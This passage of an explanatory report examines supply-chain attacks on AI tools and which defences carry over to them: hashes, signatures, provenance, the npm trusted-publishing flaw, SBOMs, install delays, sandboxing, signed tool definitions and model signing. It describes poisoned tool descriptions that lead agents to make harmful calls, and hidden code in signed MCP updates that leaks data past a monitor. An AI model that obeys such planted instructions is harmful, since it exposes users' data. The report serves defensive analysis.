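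Those numbers understate the rise because they compare five months with twelve. Per month, the increase is about sixfold. But the count depends on what Phoenix treats as one campaign. It lists waves of the same worm separately and attributes 19 of its 59 campaigns to a single group, so one group that often releases new versions can account for much of a trend. Phoenix also acknowledges that it may have seen less of what happened before 2025. Its yearly figures add up to 57 campaigns rather than 59, which is a small error but a concern in such a small data set.

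Phoenix also says that AI tooling was a delivery mechanism in at least 14 of the 59 campaigns (24%). The article's table of such attacks lists only five, and in some of those, including Miasma, AI tools were one path among several. The 24% is better read as the share of campaigns that involved AI tools, whether or not they depended on them. Phoenix recommends a scanner it sells in the same article, which is a reason to check its definitions, though several of the campaigns it lists are well documented elsewhere.

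Sonatype's *Attacking the Assembly Line* counts 3,430 warnings about malicious packages in 2025, 3.69 times what it calls the pre-AI baseline. A PDF of the study gives 4,001 warnings and a different baseline. Excluding mass campaigns, the number of distinct malicious payloads rose by just over 50%, which is probably the more useful figure. Neither comparison shows that AI caused the increase.

Counts of malicious packages vary even more. Sonatype found 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*, while its competitor JFrog found 171,592 (daily.dev). For the first quarter of 2026, Sonatype says about 4,900 packages made up 22% of the malware it found. That implies a total of roughly 22,000, a fifth of its quarterly average for 2025. Unless Sonatype changed how it counts, malicious packages became much rarer while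 Phoenix's campaigns multiplied. Both can be true, because a single automated batch of junk packages can outnumber all the serious attacks in a year.

The number of serious campaigns probably rose in 2026, since several companies independently documented many large ones. We don't know by how much, or how the risk to each user changed, because the number of people using these tools also grew.

### Which route does more harm?

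The best-documented losses came from malicious code that stole data directly. Such code copied GitHub's repositories, and in the Nx attack, ordinary code rather than AI agents took most of the secrets. Nobody has shown a loss of similar size from a poisoned tool description or rules file.

Investigators can also find attacks through the direct route much more easily. A malicious package stays in a registry's records, where anyone can examine it and search for copies. An agent that follows a hostile instruction leaves a normal-looking tool call in a log that only the user or the provider can read, and the user may have no reason to look. The lack of large confirmed losses from the context route therefore doesn't show that it does less harm.

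Some cases can't be counted under one route without misleading readers. The Cline attack, for example, probably used the context route and then the direct route. Comparing the two routes would require incident reports that record whether a model read the hostile text, whether it made the harmful call, and what the attacker got that the malware hadn't already taken. Wiz could estimate some of this for Nx only because the attackers had published the stolen files.

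## Which defences from software supply-chain security carry over to AI tools?

The largest confirmed losses came from ordinary malicious code, which software developers have spent years building defences against. An MCP server or plugin that runs on the user's machine is a package like any other, so most of these defences apply to it directly. They work less well for remote services, pages of instructions and files of model weights.

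### Fixed versions and hashes

Changing a single character of a file changes its hash, or fingerprint. A developer can record the exact version and hash of each package a project uses, and the package manager will then reject any file that doesn't match. A match proves that the file is the one the developer recorded, but not that it is safe.

Pinning a package's version and hash would have stopped the false torchtriton package, because its hash would not have matched that of the real package. It would also have protected anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to one of its 15 clean versions. But someone who first installed version 1.0.16 would have recorded the hash of the malicious file.

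A hash can reveal changes only to the files it was computed from. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, gives the example of a server that loads its main code from an outside address while it runs, so its behaviour can change even when the package stays the same.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes a stricter check. The harness records hashes of a tool's code and dependencies at registration, recalculates them before every call, and stops the call if any differ. That would catch a package an attacker altered between two calls. The check works only if the harness can read the code, which it can't do for a server on someone else's machine.

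### Signatures

A recorded hash doesn't help users judge a new version. With a digital signature, the user records the publisher's identity once and can then check that later versions come from the same publisher. To sign releases, publishers used to have to guard a secret key for years. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, replaces that key with a temporary one. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity and records the signature in a public log. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this makes keys much easier to manage and signatures easier to audit. Publishers can also search the log for signatures under their identity that they didn't make.

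A signature check could have exposed the altered Claude Code extension, but it can't rule out malware from the publisher, as in postmark-mcp. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built five MCP servers and 52 signed updates with hidden code. Every update passed the signature check and did its advertised job. When the signature and a fixed publisher key were the only protection, private data leaked in 114 of 153 test runs. The agent passed the data on in six of those runs, so the hidden code accounts for 108. The result is hardly surprising, since the researchers signed their own malware, but a hostile maintainer could do the same.

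### Provenance

The best-known framework for provenance is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), whose signed records identify the build system, build instructions and dependencies.

A package manager that required a provenance record would have rejected the malicious releases of Nx and Cline. In 2026, however, attackers published malicious packages with genuine provenance.

One victim was TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attackers planted code in a shared build cache, as in the Cline attack, and the project's release job loaded it. The code copied the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages. Their provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and source version. SLSA (2026), writing about its own framework, says that valid provenance did not protect against the attack.

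In the Red Hat attack of June 2026, part of the Miasma campaign, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen account to add a fake release workflow on temporary branches (separate copies of a project's code). BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the resulting packages had valid provenance. A rule accepting releases only from the main branch would probably have stopped this attack, but it wouldn't have stopped the one on TanStack, where every detail in the provenance record was as expected.

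### Trusted publishing and the flaw in npm

Trusted publishing removes the need for the kind of long-lived token that the Nx and Cline attackers stole. In the package's npm settings, its maintainer names a GitHub repository and the workflow file there that is allowed to release new versions. During a release, the workflow gets a signed identity token from GitHub and trades it to npm for a credential that expires within minutes. npm has offered this since July 2025 and automatically generates provenance attestations for packages published this way.

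In October 2026 the company Bloom Security disclosed a way to publish someone else's package without stealing anything. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, and The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) describe how it worked:

1. A maintainer sets up trusted publishing for a repository but hasn't yet published the package from it.
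2. The maintainer renames, transfers or deletes the repository, which frees its old name.
3. An attacker creates a repository under that name and adds a workflow file with the expected filename.
4. npm compares the names, finds that they match, and gives the attacker's workflow a publishing credential.

GitHub's token also contained the repository's permanent number, which would have revealed the switch, but npm did not check it until the first successful release. A hijacked release came with valid provenance for the attacker's repository. Because that repository had the old name, a user who checked only the name would have seen nothing wrong.

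Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month in total. That averages several hundred downloads each, so most were minor, but one package inside a popular project could still do a lot of damage. Bloom tested the whole attack only on its own package, and nobody knows whether anyone else has used the attack.

GitHub, which owns npm, received the report on 6 June, confirmed it on 9 June and announced a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first release ties it to the permanent number. As Zorz points out, GitHub didn't say whether it had also tied older configurations to their repositories.

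This was a mistake in one registry's implementation, and checking a number fixes it. A wider limitation, according to the blog *Adventures in Nodeland*, is that trusted publishing checks who published a package but not whether that person meant to. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance, from September. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, has called npm's trusted publishing promising but not yet ready for critical packages.

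npm added a partial remedy in May 2026. GitHub (2026) describes staged publishing, in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. That might have held back the TanStack packages, because the stolen token alone could not have released them. Staged publishing is optional, and it offers no protection from a maintainer who is the attacker.

### Inventories of components

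A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a product's components and their versions. When someone discovers a bad component, a company can search its SBOMs instead of every machine, though an SBOM doesn't block anything by itself. The OpenJS Foundation says the average JavaScript project has about 683 indirect dependencies, too many to remember. With an SBOM, Copay's developers could have looked up flatmap-stream as soon as npm identified it.

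CycloneDX, a common SBOM format, has a version for machine learning that also lists a product's models. A complete inventory of an AI tool would also have to include skills, hooks, rules files and MCP servers. It should record hashes too, because version numbers alone would not have distinguished the altered Claude Code extension from Anthropic's original. For a remote server, the inventory can record an address but not which code is running there.

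### Waiting before installing

Many malicious releases survive only a few hours, so a user can avoid them by waiting. Suppose a registry removes a malicious version T days after its release, and the user waits D days before installing anything new. Then

time exposed = max(0, T − D).

Waiting three days before installing new versions would have prevented exposure to the malicious versions of Nx (available for about four hours), Cline (eight hours) and the Claude Code extension (eleven hours). It would have cut the exposure to torchtriton from about five days to two. It would have made little difference for event-stream, which stayed malicious for eleven weeks, or XZ, whose backdoor went unnoticed for at least four weeks.

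Waiting to install a new release works only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. If everyone waited, fewer early users would notice anything odd, but automated scanners, like the one that flagged the Cline release, can detect a problem before anyone is harmed.

Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, has by default waited at least three days before proposing a new release. It still proposes security fixes immediately. That exemption is sensible as long as someone other than the package's author decides what counts as a security fix. The delay doesn't cover an editor extension that updates itself, or an agent that runs an install command on its own.

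### Vetting by registries

A registry can check packages before it offers them, but disguised malicious code can be hard to find. When Aun and colleagues disguised the code of their 52 malicious updates, a scan of the files flagged only one. They also ran each update for three calls with decoy data, which exposed 28. The missed updates included some that stayed dormant, waited for a particular trigger or saved data for a later call. The code-reading scanner that Kan and colleagues tested did far better, though mainly on undisguised code.

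Registries and package managers can also block some attacks without having to recognise malware. In version 12, npm no longer runs installation scripts unless the user approves them. This would have kept Cline's version 2.3.0 from installing OpenClaw, but it wouldn't have stopped torchtriton or the SANDWORM_MODE worm, which ran when a program loaded them. GitHub has also restricted when less trusted jobs can change a shared build cache. Khan described this step in an attack on Cline, and the TanStack attackers used it.

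### Least privilege and sandboxing

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires, and a sandbox is one way to enforce it. For AI tools, least privilege has an advantage over the checks above because it can limit the harm both from malicious code and from a model that has followed malicious instructions.

Aun and colleagues compared several levels of restriction on the same 153 runs:

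| Protection | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|
| **Signature and fixed publisher key** | 114 |
| **Limits on files and network addresses, with labels on the tool's replies** | 51 |
| **The same, with a new process for each call** | 15 |
| **A separate copy of the tool for each group of recipients** | 0 |

Limits on which network addresses a tool could contact did not stop it from sending stolen data to an allowed address. In one test, a tool had to send scanned invoices to a text-recognition service. Its hidden code kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and added it to the next invoice. In repeated trials, Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, a different project from the *MCPGuard* survey, always blocked a direct transfer to an unapproved address but never caught this method.

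The approach in the last row, which the researchers call germline execution, starts from a clean process that never holds user data. For each call, it makes disposable copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its recipients are allowed to see. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service never receives the salary sheet, so its hidden code cannot add salary data to what it sends.

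The method slowed typical calls to four ordinary MCP servers from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110, which matters little when the model takes seconds. The labour is a bigger burden, because someone has to label the data and decide which recipients may see each label. The researchers wrote the malicious updates themselves and built a small, fully labelled test environment, so the zero shouldn't be read as a prediction for a real company. The method also doesn't cover harmful commands to a permitted service, so postmark-mcp's extra recipient could still get through unless the rules cover individual recipients.

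### One update, three maintainers

Suppose a company approves version 1.0 of a document-tidying tool, records that version's hash, and later receives version 1.1. A sandbox lets the tool read and edit only the document it is given, with no network access.

| Check | Honest maintainer | Stolen account | Hostile maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hash** | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| **Publisher's signature** | Valid | Valid if the thief can sign as the maintainer, otherwise missing or wrong | Valid |
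| **Build record** | Matches the project | Missing if the thief uploads directly, but may match if they use the project's build system | Matches the project |
| **Sandbox** | Normal, unless a new feature needs more access | Blocks attempts to reach other files or the network | Blocks attempts to reach other files or the network |

The hash gives the same result in all three cases, so it can't identify a malicious update, but it does hold the update back until someone reviews it. The signature and build record can expose an attacker who has stolen only an upload token, as happened at Cline, but not one who controls the release process.

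If the maintainer is hostile, the build record is accurate, and a reviewer can use it to find the source code. Whether the reviewer then spots the malicious part depends on how well the maintainer has hidden it. The sandbox works the same way against a hostile maintainer as against a thief.

A malicious version could also change a bank account number in the document it was tidying. The sandbox would allow the change because the tool has permission to edit that document, and the other three checks would give the results in the table. Someone would have to compare the document before and after the edit to catch the change.

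### A remote server leaves no package to check

An MCP server on its author's machine can change between two calls without the user downloading anything. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose signing the tool's definition instead. Their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface would work like this:

1. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, inputs, version number and required permissions.
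2. The user's software checks the signature against the provider's public key.
3. The user approves the tool, and the software stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
4. If a later definition has a new version number, or the same number with different contents, the software asks the user to approve it again.

This would catch an approved weather tool whose description changes to request private files, but not new code behind an unchanged definition. ETDI can include a hash of the server's API contract (a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives), but a server can comply with that contract and still copy everything it receives.

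One of the paper's own examples has this problem. The provider of a wallpaper tool changes its code to search the user's documents, but keeps the old version number to avoid a new approval. A dishonest provider can leave the signed definition and the contract unchanged, so ETDI could miss the attack. Bhatt and colleagues published prototype code but no measured test results. In March 2026, *MCP-38* was still recommending signed definitions, stored hashes and a permanent log of changes as additions to MCP.

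Users can limit what a remote server receives, whatever code it runs. Aun and colleagues couldn't make clean copies of a remote tool, so they assumed each reply might contain anything the tool had seen before. This stopped the leaks in their test but also blocked three public posts by a harmless tool, whereas ordinary labels blocked one. If the same server is available as a package, the defender can check more by running a fixed version locally in a sandbox.

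### Instructions have no fixed effect

A hash or signature can show that a skill or tool description is the version someone approved, but not what it will do. The ETUDE experiments showed that the same model can follow a malicious description in one harness and ignore it in another.

An approval based on testing therefore applies mainly to the setup the reviewer tested. A company that changes its model may need to retest old skills, even though every hash still matches. A changed hash is still a good reason to check the text, but the scanners for doing so vary widely, as the tests of poisoned descriptions showed.

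### Signing model weights

A signature on a model proves who released the files. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, has a Model Signing specification for signing hashes of the files in a model's folder. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reported in July 2026 that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but that checking signatures at download was still a manual step. Red Hat ships a component that can check a model's signature before the model starts.

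A signature protects only the files it covers. Models come with templates and settings that determine how software presents the user's message to the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files that works when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole package and checking it before use prevents the attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open model sites rarely do this.

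A publisher's signature on a model doesn't cover converted versions of it. To run a large model on an ordinary computer, people usually quantize it, which means storing its numbers less precisely, and a third party often does the conversion. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each such change requires new hashes and a new signature.

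A stranger's signature on the converted file doesn't prove that the conversion was faithful. The best check is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. The Linux distribution Debian checks ordinary software in the same way, and over 96% of its packages can be rebuilt to the same bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information for this check.

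The 0 of 198 result measures record-keeping, and the file format has no field for some of the information. When Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers could therefore fix much of this problem with little effort.

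But an exact match proves only that the conversion was faithful. If someone trained a hidden behaviour into the original, the copy will have it too. A reviewer can search source code for a line that sends email to a stranger, but can't find the equivalent in a model by reading its billions of weights.

### Which guidance is binding?

Most rules in this area are voluntary. Nobody has to adopt SLSA, CycloneDX or the model-signing specification unless a contract or purchasing rule requires it. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force proposes a way to record a model's history, including its conversions, but Liu and Tsai note that it is an individual submission, so it has no standing as a standard. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and its 2024 supplement on generative AI are also guidance.

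The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding law for most commercial software sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, with most other duties starting on 11 December 2027. Those duties include keeping an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies, so manufacturers could leave out a dependency of a dependency, as flatmap-stream was for anyone using event-stream. The Act also generally exempts people who share free software outside any commercial activity, including many authors of MCP servers and skills.

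The Act also calls for automatic security updates by default where appropriate, with a way to opt out. This gets fixes to people who would not install them by hand, but it keeps open the channel through which the altered Claude Code extension arrived. The Act's requirement to separate security fixes from new features where technically feasible could help, since users could then delay the features without delaying the fixes.

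### What the checks cost

Holding back updates also delays security fixes. Attackers may already be exploiting the flaw that an update fixes, so a company that reviews updates slowly could be less safe than one that installs them at once.

AI agents also increase the amount to review. Bloom Security estimates that they install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, adds that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the npm flaw. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 350, the work would take

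350 × 5 minutes ≈ 29 hours a month

for a single developer. The estimate comes from a security company's own customers, and many of the installations are probably repeats that need only one review. Even a tenth of that work would tempt reviewers to approve things unread, much as users already do with permission prompts. Bhatt and colleagues list repeated approvals among the costs of ETDI for the same reason.

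A sandbox can reduce the number of updates a person has to review. If it limits a tool to the access it had when the user approved it, an update that stays within those limits could install after an automated scan and a few days' wait. A person would need to review an update only when it needs more than that, such as a new hook or permission to contact another server. Tools that already have broad access, such as those that send email or edit source code, would still need a closer review of each update.
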